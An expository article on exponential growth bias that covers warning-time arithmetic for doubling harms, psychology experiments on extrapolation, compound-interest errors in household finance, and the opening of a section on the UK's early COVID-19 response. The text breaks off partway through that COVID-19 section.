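# Exponential growth bias and the few doublings between detectable and catastrophic harm

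## How a doubling harm uses up its warning time

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition. People with this bias ignore some or all of the compounding (the growth on top of earlier growth), so they picture something closer to a straight line than to the real curve. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, call this a systematic tendency to linearize. Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, credit Wagenaar and Sagaria with the first published experiment on the bias, in 1975.

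The bias costs savers and borrowers money. It could do far more damage where the growing quantity is a harm, such as an epidemic, an invasive plant or the heat from an economy of machines that build more machines. A harm that doubles at regular intervals is too small to measure for most of its history. It then grows from one percent of a catastrophic level (one that kills most people or destroys whatever people are trying to protect) to the full level in about seven doublings. Whether people can respond in time depends on how long each doubling takes and how long the response takes.

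### The pond and the bottle

*The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 study of population, industry and pollution, describes a water lily that doubles in size every day. Left alone, it will cover its pond on day 30 and choke everything else in the water. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, so the owner has only one day to act.

The book presents this as a French riddle for children, and a footnote thanks Robert Lattès for it. The puzzle is older than that. In the New Zealand Listener's *And Still Easier* (1939), a lily covers one square foot on its first day, doubles daily and fills a lake after 237 days, and readers had to name the day on which it filled half. (A lily growing at that rate would outgrow the surface of the Earth within two months.) Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* later included a version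 with lily pads and a 48-day period as one of three questions testing whether people check their first answer. One answer key to the *Cognitive Reflection Test* lists 47 days as the correct answer and 24, which comes from halving the time instead of the area covered, as the intuitive one.

Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado at Boulder, made the same point with bacteria. He had joined efforts to restrain his town's rapid growth in the 1960s. *Exponential Recollections* dates his first talk on steady growth to 19 September 1969, and by his count he gave it some 1,500 times over the next 34 years. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the September 1978 article that grew out of the talk, puts one bacterium into a bottle at 11:00. The bacteria double every minute and fill the bottle at noon, so it is half full at 11:59 and 3 percent full at 11:55. Bartlett asked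 whether an average bacterium would perceive a problem at 11:55. He had in mind a letter to a Boulder newspaper that said population growth was no problem because the valley still had 15 times as much open space as people had already developed. That means one-sixteenth of the space was developed, which corresponds to 11:56 in the bottle, four doublings before it is full.

The crowding at the end occurs because each doubling adds more than all the growth before it. Bartlett showed this with the chessboard legend, in which the first square holds one grain of wheat and each later square holds twice as many as the one before. The fourth square holds 8 grains, while the first three together hold 7.

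### From doubling time to warning time

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, and the doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows by P percent a year multiplies every year by 1 + P/100. It has doubled after T years if (1 + P/100)^T = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + P/100).

For small P the denominator is close to P/100, and 100 × ln 2 is 69.3, so the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. This is called the rule of 70. By this rule, a quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing 7 percent a year doubles in ten. The rule fails for very fast growth. Something that grows by 100 percent a year doubles in one year, but the rule gives 0.7 years.

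The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends counting doublings instead of cases, because the number of doublings rises at a steady rate. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, he imagines a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles every minute and fills the stadium's 4 million cubic metres in 46 minutes. After 39 minutes, the water still takes up less than one percent of the stadium.

The same counting gives the warning time. Call the catastrophic level C, and let f be the detection threshold, the share of C at which people first reliably notice the harm. At detection the harm stands at f × C. After a further time W it has doubled W/T times and stands at f × C × 2^(W/T). It reaches C when 2^(W/T) = 1/f, so that

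W = T × log₂(1/f).

If f is one percent, the harm takes log₂(100), or about 6.64, doublings to reach the catastrophic level. Six doublings bring it from 1 percent to 64 percent of that level, and the seventh takes it past 100 percent. For the pond owner, f was one half and W was one day.

| Doubling time T | Warning time if f = 10% (3.32 doublings) | if f = 1% (6.64 doublings) | if f = 0.1% (9.97 doublings) |
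|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 20 years | 66 years | 133 years | 199 years |

Within each column, the harm looks the same on the day people notice it. In the one percent column, they could have half a year left or more than a century, and they can't tell which from a single measurement. They need at least two, far enough apart to give the doubling time. Nobody knows which row would apply to an automated economy, where machines do the physical and mental work.

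### The response lag

Detection by itself stops nothing. People have to agree that the harm is real, choose a countermeasure, put it in place and wait for it to work. The response lag L is the time from detection to the moment when countermeasures actually stop the growth, and the usable warning is W − L. If that is negative, the response comes too late. It is positive only if log₂(1/f) is larger than L/T, or in other words if

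f < 2^(−L/T).

L/T is the number of doublings that occur during the lag. Suppose a harm doubles every year and a working response takes ten years. The harm multiplies by 2^10, or 1,024, in that time, so people must detect it below about a thousandth of the catastrophic level to respond in time. If they notice it at one percent, it reaches the catastrophic level after 6.6 years, more than three years before the response works. If the harm instead doubled every 20 years, detecting it at 70 percent of the catastrophic level would still leave enough time for the same ten-year response.

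Some of the lag remains even after a government acts. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that European case numbers doubled about every three days at first, and that the effect of a measure typically showed only nine days, or three doublings, after it began. On 13 March 2020 the UK recommended that people with symptoms isolate themselves, and daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold over the next nine days. New infections may well have slowed sooner than case counts did, but people who had already caught the virus kept falling ill, and hospitals had to treat them. By the formula, a measure with a three-doubling lag has to start while cases are below an eighth of the number hospitals can cope with.

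Chemical and biological processes can make the lag much longer. The Club of Rome report simulates the spread of DDT, an insecticide that passes from water through plankton into fish, when farmers begin to cut their use of it in 1970 and stop altogether in 2000. The level in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after the cuts begin, and it returns to its 1970 value only in 1995. The report concludes that if controls begin only after someone has detected harm, the problem will probably get much worse before it gets better.

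### Better detectors and slower growth

The two quantities in the warning-time formula behave very differently. The detection threshold sits inside a logarithm, so a detector ten times as sensitive adds log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings however good the detector was before. The doubling time multiplies everything. If the growth rate halves, T doubles and the whole warning time doubles with it. (Strictly, this holds for the continuously compounded rate. A quantity that grows by 50 percent a year instead of 100 doubles in 1.7 years, not two.)

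For the harm that doubles yearly, with detection at one percent of the catastrophic level and a ten-year lag, the response comes 3.4 years late. With a detector ten times as sensitive, it would still be almost two weeks late. Halving the growth rate from the day of detection would leave 3.3 years to spare. Matching that through detection alone would take a detector a hundred times as sensitive as the original, because doubling the doubling time T has the same effect on the warning time W as squaring the detection threshold f. Each year cut from the lag brings the response a year earlier, so cutting it from ten years to six would be enough.

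Extra capacity adds as little warning time as a better detector does. In Bartlett's lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, the bacteria find three more empty bottles, but all four are full at 12:02. Pellis and colleagues calculated that doubling local hospital capacity, an immense effort, gained only three days. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) studied software that flags a person as suspicious after a set number of chance matches in their data. If the volume of data doubles every year, raising the required number of matches tenfold postpones the breakdown into false alerts by only about 3.3 years.

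Slower growth is the obvious remedy arithmetically, but it lengthens only the doublings that remain, so it adds the most time at or before detection and very little when one doubling is left. It is also often unwelcome, because although few people would defend an epidemic, many want a town, an industry or an economy to grow. For them, halving the growth rate is a large and immediate loss, while the harm it would delay may still be below one percent of its catastrophic level.

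### Where the arithmetic stops holding

Real quantities rarely keep one doubling time for long. According to the Club of Rome report, world population grew by about 0.3 percent a year in 1650 and 2.1 percent in 1970, so its doubling time shrank from nearly 250 years to 33. A warning time computed from the older rate would have been several times too long. By Bartlett's figures, the rate then fell to 1.7 percent by 1986 and 1.3 percent by 1999. Steady growth can also end. World oil production rose by close to 7 percent a year for about a century, until OPEC, the exporters' cartel, raised its prices in the 1970s. W is therefore the time left only if growth continues at its current rate.

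A single percentage makes the detection threshold look more certain than it is. Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, treat the time between the start of an outbreak and its first detection as a random variable, since it depends on chance events such as whether an early patient develops symptoms and sees a doctor. The catastrophic level may also be unknown. In 1972 nobody could say how much carbon dioxide or waste heat the climate would bear, so a measured amount could not be expressed as a percentage of the catastrophic level. Because warning time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, an error of a factor of two in either one shifts the warning time by only one doubling time. That shift is tolerable if T is 20 years and L is short, but it can decide the outcome when there is little usable warning to begin with.

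Harm also may not be proportional to the quantity that people count. If it rises with the square of that quantity, it doubles twice as fast, and when the harm is at one percent of its catastrophic level, the quantity is already at ten percent of its level at catastrophe. Lakes and soils can absorb some wastes with little visible damage until they are saturated, so the harm itself may give hardly any warning. The formula has to use the harm's doubling time, or people have to track the underlying quantity and know what level is dangerous.

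The condition f < 2^(−L/T) does not depend on anyone misjudging growth. An agency whose staff understand exponentials will still be late if its detectors are poor or its procedures slow. The bias could, however, lengthen L. In the extreme case that Levy and Tasoff model, a person ignores compounding altogether. If shown a harm that stands at one percent of the catastrophic level and doubles every year, that person would add one percentage point a year, expect the catastrophe in 99 years instead of 6.6, and see no reason to hurry. The cases test whether this bias is why real responses come late, or whether people saw the growth clearly and were slow for other reasons.

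## The pollution index experiment and the dispute over it

In the experiment that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people saw a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. They had to estimate intuitively what it would be five years after the last figure. The index multiplies by about 2.72 each year, so the correct answer is 22,026. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. For this series, half is about 11,000 and a tenth is about 2,200.

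An index growing this fast doubles about every eight months, or 7.2 times in the five years. That is slightly more than it takes for a harm to grow from one percent of its catastrophic level to the full level. Most people in the experiment gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than ten.

### Is 22,026 the right answer?

Much of the field builds on experiments from the 1970s, not all of which are sound. In *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022), Hamann reviews a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth and judges it seriously flawed, though researchers cite it increasingly often. He sees the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth, and he urges them to correct errors in the work they cite before those errors persist for decades. The pollution task deserves the same suspicion, and readers can check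 its arithmetic themselves.

The series is rounded to whole numbers, which distorts the small values. The ratios between neighbouring years are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69. Compounding the lowest ratio correctly for five years gives about 10,200, just under half of the official answer of 22,026, while the highest gives about 28,200. Sound reasoning could therefore lead to an answer slightly below half of the official one, but not to one below a tenth. An answer that low implies growth by a factor of less than 1.72 a year, which is below every ratio in the series. The two-thirds of participants who answered below a tenth are therefore better evidence of a bias than the 90 percent who answered below half.

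The number of steps to extrapolate can also be unclear. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, print the series with calendar years, 1971 to 1975, and give 22,026 as the best prediction for 1980. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, told some students that the same five numbers came from the last five years and asked for the value after another five, but calculated the answer only four steps beyond the last number, at about 8,100. One step changes the correct answer by a factor of 2.7. This doesn't explain the students' low answers, though, because anyone who counted five steps should have answered higher than the researchers expected, and the students answered far lower.

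Another objection is that people may not have believed that pollution could multiply 148-fold in five years. Timmers and Wagenaar accept that many readers will find 22,026 hard to believe. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all real cases of exponential growth face a limited carrying capacity, so a curve that levels off may be the better model in the long run. A low forecast might then reflect sound judgment about how things grow in the real world.

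The 1978 instructions dealt with the possibility that people expected growth to run out by asking for the value if the process went on uninhibited. Better evidence against this comes from an earlier variant in which people forecast one year at a time. Wagenaar and Timmers report that at every step people multiplied by the same factor, which was too small. If they had expected growth to run out, that factor should have shrunk from year to year.

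### A fraction of the true growth rate

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple model. Let the true series be y = e^(bx), where x is the year and b is the continuously compounded growth rate. For the pollution index b is 1, so each year multiplies the index by e, or 2.72. People extrapolate as if each year multiplied it by

α × e^(βb).

β is the fraction of the true exponent that they take into account. Someone with β = 1 and α = 1 extrapolates perfectly, and someone with β = 0 ignores how fast the series is growing. α is a general willingness to produce large numbers, whatever the growth rate. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, β was about 0.20 for most of the 1975 subjects when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. People differed mainly in α, which was typically 1 or a little more.

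With β = 0.2 and α = 1, a person treats the pollution index as growing by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, a year. That is 22 percent growth instead of 172 percent. The forecast for five years on is

148 × (e^0.2)^5 = 148 × e ≈ 402,

which is 1.8 percent of the correct answer. An α of 1.2 would raise it to about 1,000, still under 5 percent. For a graph, with β = 0.04, the forecast is 181. A person who just kept adding the last yearly increase, 93, would reach 613, so over this distance the model's answers lie close to those of straight-line extrapolation.

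The size of the error depends on how many doublings the forecast covers. With α = 1, a forecast over N doublings is too low by a factor of 2^((1−β)N), so with β = 0.2 the shortfall grows by a factor of 1.74 with each doubling. An index growing 10 percent a year goes through only 0.7 doublings in five years, and a person with this β would forecast 68 percent of the correct value, an error few people would notice. Over the 7.2 doublings of the pollution series, the same β gives a forecast 55 times too low. Someone who has always forecast slow growth reasonably well can therefore still badly underestimate fast growth.

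Schonger and Sele classify this as an "as-if" model, one that tries to predict beliefs or behaviour without describing the thinking behind them. Researchers had a long dispute over how people in the experiment actually reached their answers, though nobody supposes they took a fifth of an exponent in their heads.

### Wrong rate or wrong kind of curve

Wagenaar and his colleagues held that people recognise the growth as exponential but misjudge its rate. In *Perception of inflation* (1984), the psychologist Gregory Jones argues instead that people extrapolate a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as x² and x³. A parabola through the last three pollution figures gives 1,483 for 1980, and the fourth-degree polynomial through all five gives 4,353. Both are far too low, since an exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial.

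The two accounts predict opposite effects of showing people more data. The series 3, 20, 148 and the series 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 both cover the same growth as the five pollution figures. The simplest polynomial through seven points has higher powers than the one through three, so it rises faster, and people who used it should give higher forecasts. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people instead judge the growth rate from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers. Those differences are smaller when the series has more numbers, so forecasts would be lower.

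Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden, who had 20 seconds for each problem. The table shows the results for the series from 3 to 148, for which the researchers took about 8,100 as the correct answer. The last column is calculated from the α and β they fitted to the students' answers.

| Numbers shown | Forecast from the simplest polynomial | Students' forecast, from the fitted model |
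|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

With three numbers, students' forecasts were about the same as a polynomial extrapolation. With five or seven, their forecasts were lower, while the polynomial's were higher, which left the students far below it. The number of years the data supposedly covered made no significant difference. Wagenaar and Timmers had already seen more data lead to worse forecasts in displays without numbers, including a version of the pond problem that used duckweed instead of lilies.

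Seeing fewer numbers did not make the students more sensitive to growth. The fitted β stayed close to zero in all three groups, and only α rose, from 1.11 with seven numbers to 2.76 with three. The big jumps in the short series gave them a feeling that the answer would be large. So frequent readings, which are the best way to measure a doubling time early, may make the growth look gentler to anyone who judges it by eye.

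The year-by-year forecasts also count against the polynomial model. On a parabola through the last three pollution figures, the index doubles in the first forecast year and grows by only 35 percent in the fifth, whereas people's forecasts grew by the same factor every year. But Jones argued in 1984 that a polynomial fitted Keren's data better than a weakened exponential did. Keren replied in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (1984) that several studies had documented the gross underestimation, and that it remained unclear what computation produces it. That seems fair, since both sides accepted that people underestimate exponential growth but disagreed about the cause.

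### Turning the series upside down

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted to present growth in a way that "the average man in the street" could follow, so they tried showing a quantity that shrinks as the original grows. A rising population means fewer square miles per person, rising crime means less time between crimes, and rising prices mean fewer litres of petrol for a dollar. The inverted pollution series runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the correct value five years later is 3. The growth rate is the same in both directions, but 3 is much easier to believe than the large number the rising series reaches.

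They gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them not to use formal mathematics. One group forecast the value for 1980. The median student had a β of 0.54 to 0.65, about three times the 1975 figure for rising series. On a series as steep as the pollution index, and with α at 1, a β of 0.6 makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about 7 instead of 55. The best quarter of the students were essentially accurate. The worst quarter gained almost nothing from the switch to falling series and still had a β of 0.2 to 0.3.

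The other group had to say when the series would reach a given level, and the correct answer was always 1980. These students did even better, and even the one three-quarters of the way down the ranking answered 1980 or 1982, depending on the size of the starting numbers.

A falling series is easier because the numbers shown already cover most of its range. They run from 22,026 to 403, so the answer has to lie between 403 and zero. In the rising series, the answer is far larger than any number the person has seen. Timmers and Wagenaar compare the rising task to asking people to lift 1,000 kilograms. Nobody can do it, so the task can't be used to compare their strength. Their account would explain why β barely varied between people in 1975 and varied a good deal in 1977.

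Responses to falling series are also hard to explain if people simply draw straight lines. The upside-down index drops by 694 in its last year, so a straight line would take it below zero the year after. Any polynomial through a falling series exaggerates the decline, yet most of the students underestimated the decline.

Judgements improved less with graphs than with numbers. In a second experiment, 27 students looked at 72 graphs, each with one curve moving towards the upper edge and one towards the lower. The two curves would reach their edges at the same moment, but the students had to say which would arrive first. In 67 percent of their judgements, they chose the curve whose steepest part was already visible. The effect was large for fast growth and absent for slow growth. Timmers and Wagenaar estimated β at 0.37 or more for curves whose steepest part was visible and roughly zero for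 ordinary rising ones, though the estimate depends on several assumptions about how their model applies to graphs.

For a growing harm, the upside-down figure is the factor by which the harm must still grow to reach the catastrophic level. It is 100 when the harm is at one percent of that level, and it falls to 50, 25 and 12.5 over the next three doublings. The Boulder letter writer who counted 15 times as much open space as developed land was close to using such an index, but gave only one value, which can't show a trend. Each time developed land doubled, the ratio would have fallen, from 15 to 7, 3, 1 and then 0, which is hard to find reassuring.

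### Noisy graphs and logarithmic scales

Officials mostly see growth as points on a chart, with measurement error. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate trends in scatterplots. The researchers varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, how noisy the data were, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and whether people pointed to their answer or gave a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. They underestimated exponential trends, and when the points were noisy they sometimes mistook the exponential for a quadratic curve.

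This gives Jones's idea some support in a setting that the early number series did not cover. A parabola and an exponential both bend upwards, and scatter can hide the difference until the exponential is rising much faster, when much of the warning time has already gone. Experimenters in the 1970s and 1980s looked for a single rule, but people may well use something like a growth factor for a few clean numbers and something like a parabola for a cloud of points.

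Ciccione and colleagues found that the error shrank when the curves had no noise, when people knew more mathematics and when the axis was logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so exponential growth becomes a straight line, which people extend well. But a logarithmic chart helps people predict the date of a catastrophe more than it helps them grasp its size, because they have to convert the result back into ordinary quantities. The climb from 0.01 percent of a catastrophic level to 1 percent looks as long as the climb from 1 percent to 100 percent, and a reader who misses what the axis means could mistake the straight line for steady, manageable growth.

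### What the error does to a warning

The harm in the earlier example doubles every year and has 6.6 years to go from one percent of its catastrophic level. A person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 perceives a doubling time five times too long and expects the catastrophe in 33 years. With α = 1.2, the same person expects it in about 14 years. Someone who draws a parabola through the last three yearly values, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 percent, expects it in 26 years. All three estimates are shorter than the 99 years expected by someone who ignores compounding altogether, so that extreme case overstates the usual error. But whether Jones or Wagenaar was right makes little difference here, because in each case the person would think there was time for a ten-year response, which would come too late.

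These waiting times assume that people judge by intuition, as the experiments required. The Dutch subjects of 1977 and 1978 were students working under time pressure. An official with a spreadsheet and two good measurements can calculate the doubling time in a minute, and β then doesn't affect the forecast. Experience alone seems to help less. Timmers and Wagenaar note that in the 1975 study experience mainly raised α, so experienced people gave larger numbers but didn't follow the growth much better.

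Having a calculator may not be enough either, because people must first notice that their intuition is failing. Cordes and colleagues offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic in exponential growth tasks. The amount participants were willing to pay was barely related to how much the help would have improved their answers. They did not understand how much of their error came from the arithmetic and how much came from misunderstanding the growth itself.

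## Household saving and borrowing

Households meet exponential growth as compound interest, in which earlier interest earns interest. They have a better chance of judging it well than Wagenaar's students had with the pollution index, because the money is their own, they save and borrow for decades, and they can use a calculator. If the bias came only from hurried guesses in a laboratory, it should be hard to find in household finances.

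### Guessing the interest on a loan

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers had asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. For someone who answered $1,200, the true rate is about 35 percent a year. It is higher than the 20 percent found by dividing $200 by $1,000 because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and on average owes only a little over half of it. About 98 percent of people underestimated the rate implied by their own repayment figure.

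Households that made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, kept less of their money in shares and had a lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different. Stango and Zinman found that the errors were still linked to borrowing and saving after they controlled for many other household characteristics.

However, the question does not isolate the bias. A person who says 20 percent has overlooked the shrinking balance, which is a different mistake from ignoring interest on interest. Levy and Tasoff also point out that it was a single question, that nobody paid respondents for accuracy, and that the answers depend on what people believe about typical interest rates.

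### Neglect of compounding

Levy and Tasoff's own experiment tested people on compounding more directly. They gave 569 people from a nationally representative American panel a week to answer questions at home about assets that grow, and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Participants could use a spreadsheet or ask a friend.

The model behind the experiment describes each person by one number, a, for accuracy. The person pictures a fraction a of the interest as earning further interest and the rest as earning nothing. At an interest rate i, one dollar then seems to grow in T periods to

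(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T.

With a = 1 this is the correct compounded value, and with a = 0 it is a straight line.

At 5 percent interest a year, €1,000 grows to €2,653 in 20 years (1,000 × 1.05^20). A linear guess, which adds €50 every year, gives €2,000, a quarter too low. After 40 years it gives €3,000, less than half the correct €7,040. The median person in the experiment had an a of 0.53 and would expect about €2,160 after 20 years.

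A third of the participants had an a of exactly zero, and only 4 percent were completely accurate. Yet three-quarters knew that $100 grows to $104 in one period at 4 percent. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula does not easily explain this, because it implies that people underestimate even the first step. Most people evidently can apply a percentage once but make mistakes when applying it repeatedly.

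Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 of the participants. Among people with similar incomes, ages and education, an unbiased person held 55 to 90 percent more assets than a fully biased one. They caution that this doesn't show that the bias made people poorer. The causation could also run the other way, if people with savings learn about compounding by watching their money grow.

The median error is smaller than in the pollution experiment, but it could still matter for the yearly doubling harm of the earlier examples. Someone with an a of 0.53 would expect the catastrophe in 10.7 years instead of 6.6, and would think a ten-year response just fast enough. (Levy and Tasoff fitted the model to savings questions, so this is only a rough guide.)

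### Regular saving

Most people build up a pension from regular payments, and they underestimate the growth of these much more than the growth of a single deposit. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) reports experiments from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute in which 77 members of the public estimated what €1,000 would be worth after 20 years at 5 percent. The median guess was 84 percent of the correct value, or about €2,230, which is close to what Levy and Tasoff's median American would expect. When the saver instead paid in €1,000 every year, the median guess was 60 percent of the correct value after 20 years and 34 percent after 40.

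Neglect of compounding alone can't explain why the guesses were so low. The fund is worth €126,840 after 40 years. Someone who added up the payments correctly but applied only simple interest to each would reach €81,000. The median guess was about €43,000, hardly more than the €40,000 the saver paid in, and a quarter of the guesses were below about €24,000. McGowan and colleagues conclude that people fail to add up the contributions as well as underestimating the growth. In Levy and Tasoff's American experiment, a third of the answers about regular saving were also below the sum of the payments.

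The Irish researchers also asked 96 Dublin consumers about delay. Some had to estimate how much a person who started saving five or ten years late would need to pay in to catch up with someone who started on time. For regular saving, 74 percent of the answers were too low. People saw that a late starter would have to pay in more but underestimated how much, and a similar mistake would make a government wait too long.

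Trained people did better as a group. At a conference on economics and psychology, 39 participants, nearly all academic researchers, had 30 seconds and no calculator to estimate what €1,000 would grow to in 30 years at 5 percent interest. Their median guess was €4,500, close to the correct answer of €4,322. But a quarter guessed less than about 58 percent of the correct value, and another quarter guessed almost four times that value or more. Averaging these guesses would help, but averaging the public's guesses about regular saving would not, because nearly all of those were too low.

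### What a calculator fixes

Cordes and colleagues separated arithmetic errors, which a calculator removes, from conceptual ones, which remain because people don't know what to calculate. They asked 14 questions of 76 German business students who had studied compound interest the year before. The students answered all the questions once without a calculator and once with one, and each time estimated how likely they were to be within 10 percent of the correct answer.

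| Type of question | Within 10%, no calculator | Within 10%, with calculator | Students' own estimate, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growing sums, added or subtracted | 5% | 87% | 83% |
| Two growth rates combined, such as returns and fees | 8% | 78% | 80% |
| Yearly payments into a savings plan | 2% | 10% | 59% |

Nearly all of the error was arithmetic for a single sum but conceptual for the savings plan, and the students did not realise that they had misunderstood the plan. Without the calculator, they were overconfident on every question, giving themselves a 37 percent chance of being close when only 8 percent of their answers were. With it, they judged their accuracy well on the easier questions but badly on the savings plan. They also overpaid most for the calculator on the savings plan, offering an average of €8.65 when it raised their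 pay by €1.62.

A spreadsheet helped much less in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017). Students at the Claremont Colleges in California could earn up to $25 for an accurate answer. Those without help averaged $11.33, and those randomly given a spreadsheet averaged $11.47, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups were small, with 48 and 36 students, but the questions are probably a bigger reason for the weak result. Many involved regular payments or changing interest rates. A spreadsheet helps people who already know which calculation to do, and these students had not all taken finance courses like the German group's.

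The Claremont students also undervalued correct answers, offering an average of $5.70 for an answer that was worth about $13.70 to them. By this measure 86 percent were overconfident, and the most biased students tended to be the most overconfident. Levy and Tasoff argue that this is why the market for financial advice has not eliminated the bias, since the people who most need advice want it least. In household surveys, however, Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households used financial advice more and benefited more from it. People may seek advice because they are in debt or about to buy a house, without suspecting that they misjudge growth.

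### Stakes and experience

Larger rewards do not seem to reduce exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) cites an experiment in which raising the maximum payment for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect. Mortgages and pensions involve far more money, but a larger sum seems unlikely to help if people don't know they are making a mistake.

Experience helps people judge exponential growth when it comes with feedback. Teichman and Zamir report that Israelis who had lived through very high inflation judged exponential price rises better than Canadians did. People who made 100 forecasts of a growing series, and saw the correct value after each, became very accurate at forecasting one step ahead. When they had to forecast two steps before seeing the result, their average error was still small but about ten times larger. Levy and Tasoff found no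 relation between the bias and either age or education, so growing older is not enough. People can't practice this way for a catastrophe, because they see the outcome only once.

### Disclosure and legal limits

Teichman and Zamir argue that the law should correct for the bias. Underestimating a debt is a mistake by the borrower's own standards, so intervention is easier to justify than it is for a preference for spending now, a matter of taste that many people think the state should leave alone.

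One proposal would require lenders to state the cost of a loan in dollars when the borrower signs and again when a missed payment starts to accrue compound interest. A $1,000 loan at 10 percent a month costs $3,138 to repay after a year, but a borrower who overlooks compounding would guess $2,200. The proposal would also require every instalment to cover at least the interest due, as American law already does for high-cost mortgages. A stricter rule would forbid lenders to compound interest more often than the borrower makes payments, which would end daily compounding on credit cards that people pay monthly.

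Teichman and Zamir's most striking example is lending to people waiting for damages from a lawsuit. The median contract charged 3 percent a month, which a borrower might take for 36 percent a year, but the median effective rate was 115 percent. Monthly compounding alone raises 36 percent to only 43 percent, so most of the hidden cost must come from fees and minimum charging periods, which Teichman and Zamir would ban along with compounding.

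The evidence on disclosure is mixed. The United States has required lenders to disclose annual interest rates since 1968, and Teichman and Zamir judge that the law has had only a modest effect on the market. But a later study by Stango and Zinman, summarised by Levy and Tasoff, found that the most biased borrowers had paid higher rates than the least biased, and that the gap narrowed when the authorities enforced disclosure. This suggests that lenders had been charging some borrowers more because those borrowers misjudged interest. In research on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans meant to last until the borrower's next wage, disclosing the cost in dollars influenced borrowers more than other kinds of disclosure did.

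Showing people the result of the calculation seems to work better than teaching them to calculate it. McGowan and colleagues cite an American field study in which workers who saw their projected retirement income contributed more to their pensions. In the Irish experiments, practice with a pension calculator removed only part of the error, mainly among better-educated people without a pension. A graph of the growing sum made no difference in Levy and Tasoff's American experiment.

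For governments, Teichman and Zamir recommend expert bodies that work with data and models. They point to Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on emissions targets while elected politicians make the final decision.

### Organisations that employ people who calculate

Lenders show that an organisation can avoid the arithmetic error. Levy and Tasoff report that the largest British payday lender advertised loans at "1 percent per day". With daily compounding, a debt at that rate would grow almost 38-fold in a year, but a borrower who overlooks compounding would expect interest of only 365 percent. The lender had every reason to know the difference. A health ministry or an environmental agency can do the same calculation for a growing harm.

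The conceptual error is harder to remove, because somebody has to decide what to put into the spreadsheet. With a pollutant that never breaks down, each year's releases add to those of earlier years, like payments into a pension. If releases double every year, the total is about twice the latest year's amount, so an analyst who counted only the latest year would underestimate the total by one doubling. If releases grow by 5 percent a year, the total is about 21 times the latest year's amount, and the error is more than four doublings.

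Analysts who forecast growth correctly must also persuade people who did not do the calculation. Teichman and Zamir note that politicians may share the bias, or may judge growth correctly but answer to voters who don't. In either case, a government could respond late even if its agency's forecasts were accurate. They acknowledge that all the behavioural studies they reviewed tested individuals, so the household evidence can't show how often this happens. Finding out would require comparing what an institution's analysts forecast with what its leaders decided, and when.

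## COVID-19 in early 2020

The first wave of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom makes that comparison possible. The epidemic doubled about every three days, scientific advisers recorded their estimates as they went, and a public inquiry has since reviewed the main decisions. Here the catastrophic level is the number of patients at which hospitals run out of intensive care beds. During those weeks, researchers also tested how well the public understood the growth.

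### Experiments on the public

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, surveyed 459 university students on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed. None of the students studied science, technology or mathematics, and the researchers asked them not to use a calculator. The survey described a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group read that cases grew by 26 percent a day and estimated the number after 30 days. Their median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer is about a million. A second group read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth, and gave a median answer of 256,000.

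Cases double ten times in those 30 days. The median student's estimate reflected about four doublings in the first group and about eight in the second. Stating the growth as a doubling time cut the error from six doublings to two, or from 18 days of growth to six.

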